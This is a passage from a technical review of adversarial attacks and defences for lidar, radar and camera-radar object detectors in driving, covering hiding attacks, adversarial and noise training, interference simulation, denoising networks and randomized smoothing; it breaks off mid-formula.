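To score a detector, researchers match its boxes to the real objects. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match an object, and recall is the share of objects that have a matching box. For a match, many benchmarks require a minimum intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The driving dataset nuScenes uses the distance between the boxes' centres instead.

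Average precision (AP) combines the two measures. In its simplest form, the evaluator sorts the boxes by confidence, notes the precision each time another real object appears in the list, and averages these values over all real objects. An object that never appears counts as zero. In a scene with three cars, a few changes to the list have very different effects:

| Boxes from most to least confident | Average precision |
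|---|---|
| car, false, car, false, car | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76 |
| The same, with a false box added at the top | (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.50 |
| The same, with a false box added at the bottom | 0.76 |
| The same, with the first car hidden | (1/2 + 2/4 + 0) / 3 = 0.33 |

Average precision gives a hidden car 10 m ahead the same weight as a hidden car parked 80 m away. It also averages over a whole dataset, so an attack that reliably hides one chosen vehicle may hardly change it. Studies of such attacks usually also report a success rate for each object.

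### A hiding attack and two defences, tested on lidar

The clearest example of adversarial training for a detector comes from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and produces much denser point clouds than car radar. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) simulated an object on a car's roof and optimised its shape so that the detector missed the car. The same shape had to work on all cars in all scenes.

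Detectors first propose many overlapping boxes for the same car and discard the duplicates later. An attack that suppresses only the best proposal achieves little, since the next best takes its place. Tu and colleagues therefore minimise a sum over every proposal whose confidence s and overlap with the true box both exceed 0.1:

L_hide = −Σ IoU_i · ln(1 − s_i)

The sum falls as the confidences approach zero, and it gives more weight to proposals that fit the car well. Against PIXOR, a detector that divides space into small cells and records which ones contain points, the attack hid 77% of the cars it had previously detected. Against PointRCNN, which makes a proposal from every point, the attack hid 32% of the cars, and almost none of those close to the sensor. Tu and colleagues suggest that a nearby car produces so many points, and therefore so many proposals, that the attack can't suppress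 them all. If this is right, a radar detector of the same design would be much less protected, because a car produces far fewer radar points.

Tu and colleagues then retrained PIXOR in two ways. One added randomly shaped objects to car roofs in the training data. The other was adversarial training. Optimising a new shape for every batch would take too long, so they changed the shape by one step for each update of the network's weights and replaced it with a new random shape every 30 steps. They tested each retrained network against a freshly optimised shape, as a fair test requires.

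| Training | Success with a free shape | Success with a couch | Success with a canoe | Average precision without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3% | 68.6% | 59.5% | 74.37 |
| Random shapes | 14.4% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 74.92 |
| Adversarial training | 10.8% | 5.6% | 18.7% | 73.97 |

Random shapes account for about 95% of the improvement against free shapes, although random noise was a poor substitute for PGD on images and spectrograms. The attacker here controls a mesh with only 162 corners (486 coordinates), so random samples cover the possible shapes better than random noise covers 16,384 spectrogram cells. Rooftop cargo is also rare in the original data, so the network learns something new from any example of it.

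These percentages come from lidar, so they are only indirect evidence for radar. Tu and colleagues left out every vehicle with fewer than ten lidar points, a rule that would exclude most pedestrians and many distant cars from a radar dataset. They also trained only against attacks that hide objects, so the results do not show whether the retrained networks resist attacks that create false objects or misplace real ones.

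### Stability training on range-Doppler maps

Stability training also uses random perturbations. It trains a network to give the same output for a clean input and a noisy copy. Sun, Servadei and colleagues (2022) applied it to range-Doppler maps from millimetre-wave radars in an office in *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks*. Their network takes the same kind of map as a detector, but it only classifies the number of people present, from zero to eight, and does not output their positions.

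The network receives the real and imaginary parts of two maps. One covers a single frame, and the other uses the average chirp from each of many consecutive frames to separate velocities more finely. For every clean input x, Sun and colleagues make a copy x' by adding independent Gaussian noise to each value, then pass both through the network. A middle layer summarises each input as an embedding f, a list of 32 numbers, and the last layer gives the probabilities P of the nine counts. The loss is the unweighted sum of four terms:

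L = L_rank + ‖f(x) − f(x')‖₂ − Σ y_j ln P_j(x) − Σ P_j(x) ln P_j(x')

The first term groups the embeddings of frames with the same number of people and arranges the groups by count. The second penalises any distance between the clean and noisy embeddings. The third is the ordinary classification loss on the clean input, and the fourth penalises differences between the clean and noisy probabilities.

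This resembles the TRADES loss, which also adds a penalty for changed outputs to the loss on clean data, but the noise here is random, so training needs no inner loop. Each batch takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. Sun and colleagues call the fourth term a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy, which is larger by the entropy of the clean output. If both outputs give each of two counts a probability of 50%, the divergence is zero but the cross-entropy is 0.69. The formula therefore also rewards confident answers, even on ambiguous frames.

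Adding independent noise to a complex range-Doppler map is physically reasonable, because receiver noise stays nearly independent from cell to cell after the Fourier transforms. Sun and colleagues taper the samples before each transform, which correlates the noise in neighbouring cells and makes the independent-noise model less exact. They chose a noise variance of 0.01 by searching on their validation data. This variance cannot be converted to a signal-to-noise ratio without the scale of the input.

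The measured gain in accuracy is small. The baseline network, trained on about 1.5 million frames without augmentation, counted correctly in 65.81% of test frames. Stability training averaged 66.96% over ten runs, with a spread of 0.56 percentage points. Those runs also used augmented training data, so noise and the two stability terms account for at most part of the 1.15-point difference. A version with an older loss for arranging the embeddings scored about two points lower, at roughly 65%, no better than the baseline.

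Most of the paper is about a different method, which gives extra weight to misclassified frames according to how much each input value contributed to the error. This raised accuracy by three to four percentage points over retraining with equal weights. Sun and colleagues did not test noisy or adversarial inputs, so none of their figures measures robustness. They mention protection from adversarial attacks as a reason to add noise, but noise did not protect the spectrogram networks of Czerkawski and colleagues against PGD.

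A detector could use the same idea by comparing its presence probabilities for the clean and noisy maps in every cell, and its box positions only in cells with a real object. The presence comparison would need separate averages for empty and target cells, for the same reason the attack loss does.

### AOHDL and its single attack column

In *AOHDL*, Akhtar, Li and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that their method protects radar target detection from attack. Their system estimates a target's range and velocity from two sets of features, one from the received pulses and one from the range-Doppler map. Each set passes through a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces artificial samples and the other learns to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks and does not by itself mean adversarial training.

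The stated threat is spoofing, but Akhtar and colleagues evaluate the system in simulation. They also define five types of digital attack: untargeted (any wrong output counts as success), targeted (the attacker chooses the output), universal, black-box and white-box. These types overlap, since a white-box attack can also be targeted or universal. The accuracy results do not separate them. They compare the undefended system, OHDL, with the defended one under a single condition labelled "with attack":

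| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OHDL without attack | 99.40% |
| OHDL with attack | 97.52% |
| AOHDL with attack | 99.10% |

Akhtar and colleagues recover 1.58 of the 1.88 percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack. However, the attack was weak, leaving the undefended system 97.52% accurate, whereas PGD reduced undefended spectrogram networks to zero. The result is therefore little evidence of how the defence would perform against a strong attack. The comparison also omits AOHDL's accuracy without an attack, so it does not show how the defence affects clean accuracy.

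Two more tables give errors at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 30 dB. AOHDL has a smaller error than OHDL at every level in both, and in one table its error at 30 dB is 0.0000. An error that low is very unlikely on measured radar signals, which have finite resolution and real clutter. The results are a reason to test the design on recorded data with PGD at several budgets, computing gradients through the whole system, but they do not establish that it resists spoofing or strong digital attacks.

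### What an attack can change in a radar point cloud

Many car radars output a list of detected points instead of a map. *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Zaumseil, Engert and colleagues, 2026) describes each point by its distance, azimuth angle, radial velocity and radar cross-section, a measure of reflected strength corrected for distance. An attacker who edits the list can move a point by changing its distance or angle, add a false point, delete a real one, or change a point's velocity or radar cross-section without moving it.

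A point's values depend on one another, so some edits create points that no echo could produce. If an attacker moves a point from 50 m to 55 m and keeps its cross-section, the received power should fall by 1.7 dB, because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance. A network that receives only the final list of points cannot check this, though an earlier stage of the radar could.

An attacker can add points with velocities different from that of a car's body and still have them look plausible, because the wheels produce such points too. All parts of the body move together, but the top of a rolling wheel moves at twice the car's speed, and the part touching the road is momentarily still. If a car approaches head-on at 10 m/s, its wheels can produce points with any velocity between 0 and 20 m/s. Zaumseil and colleagues use these points to improve detection just before a crash. A filter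 that removed every point slower or faster than the body would discard them.

The effect of an added point depends on how the network arranges the data. Zaumseil and colleagues project the points onto a top-down image of the scene, with separate channels for distance, velocity and strength. They then replace each pixel with the value of largest magnitude in its neighbourhood to compensate for sparse data. With a three-by-three neighbourhood, one point fills nine pixels. False points spread in the same way as real ones, and where they overlap, the value of larger magnitude is kept. If several points project to the same pixel, only the first in the list is kept, so the order of the list can matter.

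Other networks divide space into small boxes called voxels and count the points in each. Each count must be a non-negative whole number, but PGD does not enforce this and may raise a count from 2 to 2.3. Rounding after the attack restores a valid count, but it also turns 2.3 back into 2, and it removes every change if the limit is below 0.5 per voxel. A limit of 1 allows one point more or fewer in each voxel, which could add thousands of points across thousands of empty voxels. A useful attack limit must also cap the total number of changed points.

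How a lidar detector represents its input affects its robustness. Tu and colleagues replaced PIXOR's record of occupied cells with features that a small network learned from the points in each vertical column. With the rest of the detector unchanged, the roof attack became much less effective. Radar produces fewer points, and they include velocity, so radar developers would have to repeat the comparison on their own data.

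### Why a CFAR threshold blocks the gradient

Editing a finished point cloud assumes access to the list. To find out which points a change in the signal could move, add or delete, a researcher has to include CFAR in the attack. Suppose the CFAR factor is 12 dB and a cell lies 13 dB above the background:

| Drop in the cell's amplitude | Level above background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.00 dB | Point present |
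| 5% | 12.55 dB | Point present |
| 10% | 12.08 dB | Point present |
| 11% | 11.99 dB | Point gone |

Between 0% and 10%, the point remains, so the gradient of its existence is zero and the gradient PGD uses does not indicate that a slightly larger step would delete it.

A researcher can replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth weight between 0 and 1, where m is the number of decibels above the threshold:

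w = 1 / (1 + e^(−km))

With k = 2, the cell at 13 dB has a weight of 0.88, which changes by about 0.21 per decibel, a large enough gradient for PGD to use. With k = 20, the curve is closer to the real threshold, but the weight rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the gradient vanishes again. Because the smooth curve only approximates the radar's behaviour, the researcher should use it to search for attacks but count successes with the real threshold.

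An attacker can also delete the point by raising the background estimate. If CFAR averages 16 reference cells of power 1, raising one of them to 5.1 lifts the average by 1 dB and the point disappears. The changed cell is only 7 dB above the original background, so it does not become a new point. An attack that changes only cells that are already detections would exclude this method.

A search without gradients doesn't need the smooth replacement. PIXOR marks each cell as occupied or empty, which blocks gradients much as CFAR does, so Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It combines the most successful shapes from one round, adds random changes and tests the results. On a version of PIXOR that allows gradients, this search did about as well as a gradient-based attack.

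The example also shows that weak points can disappear without an attacker. A disturbance with about half the average amplitude of the background noise is enough to cause the 11% drop in amplitude that removes the weak point. If the echo is steady, noise alone removes it in roughly one frame in five. A point 30 dB above the background must lose 87% of its amplitude to disappear. A limit on the number of deleted points counts both deletions equally, although weak points disappear constantly and deleting the stronger one requires a strong signal. Networks trained on recorded radar data have already seen many weak points appear and disappear, which may make them fairly tolerant of random deletions.

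### Camera-radar fusion under three kinds of radar error

Tests of combined camera and radar systems seem to confirm this tolerance. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) altered the radar points in nuScenes but not the camera images. Of the five models tested, RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the image.

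They changed the distance of the radar points by a set percentage, removed a share of the points, or added false ones. They call these changes attacks, but chose their severity in advance instead of searching for the most harmful version. The results describe corruption robustness and cannot serve as robust accuracy under a worst-case attack. The table shows the strongest setting of each:

| Radar data | CRN, average precision | RADIANT, average precision | Rise in average distance error, other three models |
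|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.575 | 0.380 | – |
| Distance wrong by 200% | 0.530 | 0.365 | 13% to 21% |
| 70% of points removed | 0.559 | 0.370 | 2% to 4% |
| 50% false points added | 0.537 | 0.372 | 1% to 3% |

CRN lost at most 8% of its average precision, and RADIANT at most 4%. Adding 10% false points raised both scores slightly (CRN's from 0.575 to 0.582), so differences of less than about 0.01 mean little.

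A distance error of 200% could make a car 20 m away appear to be 60 m away. Yet the average position error of CRN's matched boxes rose only from 0.416 m to 0.453 m. This average excludes boxes too far from any object to match, but a detector that relied on radar for distance would still do far worse. Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that the detectors usually find candidate objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that fit them. Learned weights further reduce the influence of doubtful points, and some designs fall back almost entirely on the camera.

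The camera tests fit this explanation. Strong blur reduced CRN's average precision by about 25%, and even the weakest vertical motion blur raised Cam&mmWave's distance error by 251%. CRN's clean score was 0.473 in these tests and 0.575 in the radar tests, so the losses are not directly comparable. The camera tests may also understate the dependence on cameras, because Zhou and colleagues (2026) blurred only the front camera's images. Under most kinds of strong blur, both detectors levelled off at about 75% of their clean score, possibly because the other cameras still worked.

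There is no measurement of CRN without radar, so its fall from 0.575 to 0.530 under the largest distance error is hard to interpret. If its score without radar were 0.54, clean radar data would add only 0.035 and the error would more than cancel that benefit, which would mean that radar hardly matters to CRN. If the score were 0.40, radar would add 0.175 and the error would remove only about a quarter of it, which would mean that CRN makes good use of radar and withstands large errors in it. The small change in position error makes the first case more plausible.

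Rejecting radar points that contradict the camera is a useful defence while the camera works, but it may fail at night, in fog or in glare, when the camera is least reliable and the car most depends on its radar. Zhou and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time, so their results don't show how well the defence works when both are disturbed at once.

Random edits also test point-cloud networks only mildly. If a car has five radar points and each is independently removed with a 70% chance, all five disappear in only 17% of cases. An attacker who can choose which points to remove needs to delete only those five, which may be a tiny share of the cloud. Randomly scattered false points rarely form a convincing object, but an attacker could place a small group with matching velocities near a real object.

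Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose that future systems compare the camera's and radar's distance estimates, d_c and d_r, and divide the difference by their combined uncertainty:

disagreement = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r)

Their formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the camera estimates 20 m with an uncertainty of 2 m, and the radar measures 60 m with an uncertainty of 0.3 m, the disagreement is about 17, which clearly indicates a fault. A false radar distance of 21 m gives a disagreement of 0.4 and goes undetected. The comparison also does not show which sensor is wrong, so they suggest checking both against a prediction from earlier frames.

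They also suggest training on a mixture of clean data, damaged images, damaged radar points and samples with one sensor missing, so that the network learns how much to rely on each sensor. They have not tested any of these proposals. Adversarial training on radar would fit this scheme if the inner loop edited the radar points while the camera images were blurred or dark, because the network could not then lower its loss just by ignoring the radar.

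## Training with added noise and simulated interference

In augmentation with noise or interference, a program draws each disturbance at random and adds it to a recording. This avoids the search for harmful changes that adversarial training requires, so a batch takes little more computation than in ordinary training. The benefit depends on how closely the added disturbance resembles the real noise or interference a radar receives.

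### Noise in the samples and noise in the map

To add noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), a program measures the average power P of the sampled signal, then adds an independent complex Gaussian number to every sample. These numbers have an average power of

σ² = P · 10^(−SNR/10)

With P = 1 and a ratio of 10 dB, the noise power is 0.1, so the real and imaginary parts each have a standard deviation of 0.22.

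A signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB in the samples is a very mild disturbance, because the Fourier transforms add 45 dB of gain for a frame of 32,768 samples, which puts a steady echo 55 dB above the noise in the map. The rise in the map's noise floor is a more useful measure of how strong the added noise is. A 12 dB rise weakens every echo relative to the noise about as much as doubling its distance would, and it takes added noise with about 15 times the power of the noise already in the recording.

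Some developers instead add Gaussian noise to the finished decibel map, which has a very different effect:

| | Background cell | Target cell 40 dB above it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the samples, as strong as the receiver noise | Average power rises by 3 dB | Typical change of 0.06 dB |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 3 dB added to the decibel map | Average level unchanged, typical change of 3 dB | Typical change of 3 dB |

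Noise added to the samples acts like receiver noise, hiding weak targets and leaving strong ones almost untouched, whereas noise added to the decibel map changes strong and weak cells equally. Noise in the map is closer to how a target's reflected strength varies as the target turns, although a real target's neighbouring cells would tend to vary together.

*Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise and random rotations during training made a radar detector worse, and concludes that simple augmentation cannot make radar data more diverse. This conclusion is too broad, because the result depends on which augmentations are used. Rotating a range-azimuth map like a photograph, for example, mixes distance with direction. Sun and colleagues also warn that noise with too high a variance considerably changes the intensities in a range-Doppler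 map. But they still augment their maps in other ways, by shifting them along the range axis and flipping the velocity axis, which turns an approaching person into a receding one.

*Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) uses similar augmentations. It scales the magnitude of the whole radar tensor by a random factor, typically 1.7 dB, rotates the phase by a random angle and swaps left and right. When it flips the velocity axis, it also reverses the velocity in the label. Sun and colleagues need no such correction because their labels are head counts, which do not depend on the direction people walk.

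### A burst from two crossing chirps

Interference from another radar has much more structure than noise. Suppose two chirps with slopes S₁ and S₂ reach the same frequency at time t = 0. After mixing, the difference between their frequencies remains:

Δf(t) = (S₁ − S₂) · t

The result is another chirp, whose slope is the difference between the two slopes, as Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, also derive. The low-pass filter passes it only while |Δf| is below the cut-off frequency B_IF, which is from −B_IF/|S₁ − S₂| to +B_IF/|S₁ − S₂|. The disturbance therefore lasts

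T_burst = 2 · B_IF / |S₁ − S₂|

With a cut-off of 10 MHz and slopes of 30 and 20 MHz per microsecond, the burst lasts 2 × 10/(30 − 20) = 2 µs. *Integrating Sensing and Communication in Cellular Networks via NR Sidelink* (2021) omits the factor of 2 from the formula. That version is correct if "bandwidth" covers both negative and positive frequencies.

The burst lengthens quickly as the slopes approach each other. The table assumes a 20 µs chirp with a slope of 30 MHz/µs that the other chirp crosses in the middle:

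| Slope of the other radar | Length of the disturbance | Share of the chirp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MHz/µs | 1 µs | 5% |
| 20 MHz/µs | 2 µs | 10% |
| 29 MHz/µs | 20 µs | 100% |

Longman and colleagues simulate long-range radars with chirp slopes of 9 to 11 MHz/µs and short-range radars with slopes of 27 to 33 MHz/µs. Because two radars of the same type have similar slopes, they interfere with each other for longer than two radars of different types.

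During the burst, the difference frequency sweeps at a steady rate through every beat frequency the receiver accepts, so the range transform spreads the burst over all distances. The burst's timing and phase usually change from one chirp to the next, so the Doppler transform also spreads it over all velocities, making the whole map noisier.

If M of the N samples in each chirp contain interference with power I, and the noise has power σ² in every sample, the floor rises by

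10 log₁₀(1 + M·I / (N·σ²)) dB

At 20 million complex samples per second, a 2 µs burst covers 40 of the 400 samples in the chirp. If the burst is 20 dB above the noise, the floor rises by 10 log₁₀(1 + 0.1 × 100) = 10.4 dB. An echo that was 20 dB above the floor is now only 9.6 dB above it, so a CFAR detector with a threshold 10 dB above the floor misses it. If the other radar hits only a quarter of the chirps, the floor rises by 5.4 dB and the echo, now 14.6 dB above it, is still detected.

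### Nearly equal slopes and false targets

If the two radars' chirps have equal slopes, their difference frequency is constant, so the other radar's chirp produces a steady tone, as an echo does. The range transform concentrates this tone into a peak. A chirp that arrives 0.3 µs after the radar starts its own looks like an echo from 45 m away. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (2026) calls this correlated interference and the kind that raises the noise floor uncorrelated interference.

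Interference produces a sharp peak only if the two radars' chirp slopes match very closely. A slope difference ΔS makes the tone drift by ΔS·T over a chirp of length T. Range cells are 1/T apart in frequency, so the peak smears over about ΔS·T² cells. For a 20 µs chirp, a difference of 0.05 MHz/µs smears it over 20 cells. To keep the smear within one cell, two slopes near 30 MHz/µs must agree to within 0.0025 MHz/µs, or about 0.01%. Radars with the same factory settings could match this closely, but two designs that are merely similar would produce a long smear.

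The two radars' timing must also match for a false target to appear. *Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation Using Adaptive Noise Canceller* (2019) describes an experiment with two identical radars that sweep 750 MHz in about 30 µs and accept beat frequencies up to 9 MHz. A false target appears only if the frequency difference between the radars falls within those 9 MHz. With random timing, the probability of this is 9/750 = 1.2%. The radars' clocks also drift relative to each other, so the false target moves across range cells within a frame and spreads out in velocity.

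Even when the chirp slopes of the interfering and victim radars differ too much to produce a sharp peak, they can be close enough for the interference to contaminate every sample of the chirp. *Matrix-Pencil Approach-Based Interference Mitigation for FMCW Radar Systems* (2021) points out that methods that cut out and reconstruct the damaged samples then fail because no clean samples remain.

### Adding interference to training recordings

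The formulas above are enough to simulate interference on any recording that includes the sampled signal:

```
draw the number of interfering radars
for each of them:
    draw its slope, start frequency, chirp period, timing, direction and power
    for each chirp in the recording:
        compute the frequency difference Δf(t)
        keep the part of the chirp where |Δf(t)| < B_IF
        add it to the samples of every antenna, with the phase for its direction
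run the normal processing, including CFAR if the network reads points
keep the label if the target is still detectable
```

The program has to add the interference before the magnitude step. If a dataset contains complex maps but no raw radar samples, the program can process the interference separately, with the same transforms and tapering, and add the result to the map, because every step up to that point is linear. This does not work with power maps or point clouds.

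The ranges from which the program draws its values determine what the network learns to tolerate. If the training interference is only a few decibels stronger than the signal, the training data contain no cases like the earlier example, in which the difference was 41 dB. Clock drift also belongs in the simulation, because without it every false target would perfectly imitate an echo. Longman and colleagues include this drift.

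Keeping a target's label after adding interference is reasonable while the target remains visible. Suppose a car's echo is 40 dB above the background, a pedestrian's is 12 dB above it, and a burst of interference raises the background by 15 dB. The car's echo is still 25 dB above the background, but the pedestrian's is now 3 dB below it. A network trained to report the pedestrian in this case can lower its loss only by guessing from other clues, such as where pedestrians usually appear in the dataset, and is likely to produce false detections on the road.

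When added interference hides a pedestrian's echo, the developer can leave the affected cells out of the loss. Relabelling them as background would be no better than keeping the pedestrian label, because it would teach the network that a disturbed area is empty. A program can find these cells by measuring the echo in the clean recording and comparing it with the new noise floor. If the network reads several frames at once, the label can stay as long as the neighbouring frames show the pedestrian.

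The correct label for a false target is "no object", but a sharp false target in a single frame can look exactly like a real one. The network then receives nearly identical inputs with opposite labels and can learn only how common each label is. To tell them apart, it needs a difference such as smearing from clock drift or a position that jumps between frames.

### Augmentation that moves recorded targets

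Radar datasets are often small, so some augmentation methods use the physics of radar to generate synthetic recordings. *RADIO* (2020) creates images of objects at new distances. It used a 300 GHz laboratory radar with a range resolution of 0.75 cm to record six objects: a trolley, a bicycle, a traffic cone, a mannequin, a sign and a stuffed dog. The network was trained on images from 3.8 m and tested on images from 6.3 m.

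The method changes each image in four ways:

- **Attenuation:** it weakens or strengthens the object's pixels according to a straight line fitted to measurements of received power at different distances.
- **Resolution:** it resamples the image, because a cell of fixed angular width becomes wider with distance.
- **Speckle:** it multiplies the pixels by random factors with mean 1 and a variance between 0.01 and 0.15.
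- **Background:** it uses CFAR to separate the object from its surroundings and changes only the level of the surroundings.

The doctoral thesis *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (Sheeny, 2020) reports what each change contributes. Every row after the first uses 19,950 training images.

| Training data | Accuracy at 6.3 m |
|---|---|
| Original images | 39.15% |
| With image-style shifts and mirroring | 82.13% |
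| The same, with speckle and background | 83.83% |
| The same, with attenuation, resolution and background | 94.89% |
| All of these changes | 99.79% |

Most of the gain over image-style augmentation comes from simulating distance, the only condition deliberately changed between the training and test images. Speckle and background changes add less than two percentage points on their own. The simulated speckle is also physically unrealistic if the random factor multiplies the images' decibel values directly. A factor of 1.1 would then raise a 40 dB pixel by 4 dB and a 10 dB pixel by 1 dB, whereas the same factor applied to the power would raise both by 0.4 dB.

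Sheeny also tested the network on 198 laboratory scenes with several objects and a wall behind them. When the network received the exact position of each object, mean average precision rose from 51.8% with image-style augmentation to 66.3%. When CFAR located the objects, it rose from 42.4% to 57.1%. These gains are useful, but none of the tests took place on a road. The tests measure how well the network copes with new distances and cluttered scenes, and provide little evidence of how it handles noise or interference from other radars.

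*Deep Radar Detector* (Brodeski, Bilik and Giryes, 2019) changes the samples from 77 GHz car radars instead of the image. The recordings come from factory calibration, in which a radar on a turntable measures a small metal reflector in a chamber with absorbing walls. The reflector's direction is known precisely, but the reflector stands at only two distances and never moves.

An echo is a steady tone, so multiplying its samples by another tone changes its frequency and therefore its apparent distance. Doing the same from chirp to chirp changes its apparent velocity. Multiplying sample n of N by e^(j2πkn/N) moves the peak by k range cells and leaves the phase differences between the antennas unchanged. Brodeski and colleagues multiply the tapering coefficients by this factor, so the shift adds almost no computation. However, the shift does not weaken the echo, even though an echo that moves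 from 5 m to 50 m should lose 40 dB.

They used 26,300 frames from 263 radars and kept the radars for training, validation and testing separate. The table compares their network with the better result of two CFAR settings, followed by a standard method of estimating angles:

| Share of detections close enough to the true value | Network | Conventional processing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and velocity | 99.7% | 98.7% |
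| Azimuth | 97.5% | 89.7% |
| Elevation | 93.0% | 73.2% |

The angle comparison favours the network because the conventional method used a calibration averaged over the 158 training radars, when it would normally use one for each individual radar. The network's real advantage is that it doesn't need individual calibration.

Brodeski and colleagues then trained the network for another 200 epochs with random noise levels from 0 to 40 dB, and it outperformed conventional processing across the SNRs they tested. Each frame contains one reflector in an empty chamber, so this is evidence of tolerance to receiver noise, but not to clutter or interference. They report no results without the shifts in distance and velocity, so the effect of that augmentation is unknown.

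### Cleaning the signal first

A developer can also leave the recogniser unchanged and train a separate network to remove the interference before recognition. In an early example, *A Deep Learning Approach for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (2019), Mun, Kim and Lee trained a recurrent network on 150,000 simulated chirps with one to four interfering radars. The network takes the samples of one chirp and outputs them as they would have been without interference. Over 50 simulated scenes, the ratio of the signal to the remaining interference and noise averaged 26.1, apparently in decibels, against 23.4 and 22.7 for two conventional methods.

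In *Fully Convolutional Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation*, Ristea, Anghel and Ionescu (2020) convert the samples of a chirp to a spectrogram, in which the echoes are horizontal or vertical lines and the interference is a slanted line. Their network turns the spectrogram into a clean range profile. They also published a dataset of 48,000 simulated signals, each with one to four targets and one interfering radar, so that others could compare methods on the same data. Its signal-to-noise ratios range from 5 to 40 dB and its signal-to-interference ratios from −5 to 40 dB, which leaves out the strongest interference.

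| Method | Improvement in SNR | Separation of targets from noise (AUC) | Error in target amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting strong samples to zero | 5.4 dB | 0.951 | 1.27 dB |
| Smaller network | 10.5 dB | 0.965 | 2.21 dB |
| Larger network | 13.1 dB | 0.972 | 1.22 dB |
| True signal without interference | 13.1 dB | 0.978 | 0 dB |

The AUC is 1 if some threshold separates every target from the noise and 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. The larger network is almost perfect by the first measure, which covers only the strongest target in each signal. A network could erase a pedestrian's weak echo beside a car's strong one and still score well. The output contains only magnitudes, so a radar cannot compute velocities or angles from it. Ristea and colleagues show only one example with measured signals.

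Cleaning the signal requires no object labels, because the clean signal is the training target, and it helps CFAR and tracking as well as the recogniser. However, cleaning can also discard information. It may leave a smooth, empty patch where a pedestrian was, whereas a recogniser that receives the disturbed signal can learn that the region is unreliable. Neither Mun and colleagues nor Ristea and colleagues measured recognition, so their results do not show which approach is better. A fair comparison would use the same simulated interference for both and count missed and false objects.

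More recent work describes the limits of removing interference in dense traffic. *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (2025) notes that these methods, including neural networks, get worse as the number of interfering radars grows, because interference bursts overlap with the echoes in both time and frequency. *Deep Generative Models for Bayesian Inference on High-Rate Sensor Data* (2025) says that the growing variety of radar waveforms makes simple methods less effective, and treats interference as structured noise that a generative model can learn.

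In the largest test with measured interference, Longman and colleagues at General Motors exposed three car radars to as many as 30 others, both in an absorbing chamber and outdoors. Their simulation agreed with the measurements to within about 1.5 dB, which suggests that simulated bursts used for augmentation can have realistic strength. In their simulated traffic, the probability of detecting a target stayed above 95% when few vehicles were on the road but fell below 20% in the worst cases. Detection was worse in medium traffic than in heavy traffic, because in heavy traffic other vehicles block most of the interfering signals.

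Longman and colleagues tested detectors with fixed and CFAR thresholds, not neural networks. Comparable measurements for networks trained on simulated interference are hard to find. In *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets* (2025), Morales and Habibi simulate sensor failures and interference in camera and radar data, but they train a network to identify the type of damage, not to detect objects despite it. The network chose the correct category out of 11 in 54.4% of cases, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

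### What random noise reveals about worst cases

A network's error rate under random noise is related to its distance from the nearest adversarial example. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value causes errors at a rate μ, the distance to the decision boundary, as an L2 size, is

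d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23.

The size of the noise depends on the number of input values, although that number does not appear in the formula. A 128 by 128 spectrogram with real and imaginary parts has 32,768 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically has an L2 size of 0.1 × √32,768 = 18. The classifier remains correct under 99% of random changes of this size, but an attacker can cause an error with a chosen change 78 times smaller. If all the classifier's weights have the same size, the attacker needs to change each value by only 0.0013.

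If further training on noise with σ = 0.1 cut the error rate from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the boundary would only double, to 0.48. To withstand a change of 0.1 in every input value, the classifier would have to keep its error rate at 1% under noise with σ = 7.8. This explains why training with strong noise did not protect Czerkawski and colleagues' networks from PGD attacks.

Ford and colleagues found that image networks follow the formula fairly closely, even though they are not linear. In one example, a network labelled a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted as an error, PGD found one at 0.024, so a distance calculated from the error rate for one wrong class can greatly overstate the safe distance.

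Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both increased noise tolerance and the distance to the decision boundary, but noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training on distance. Noise augmentation is therefore a sensible defence against noise and gives some protection from very small attacks, but it cannot replace adversarial training.

### Randomized smoothing

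Noise can provide a guarantee if the network also uses it when making decisions. In randomized smoothing, the system makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one and outputs the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 size below R can alter that answer, where

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

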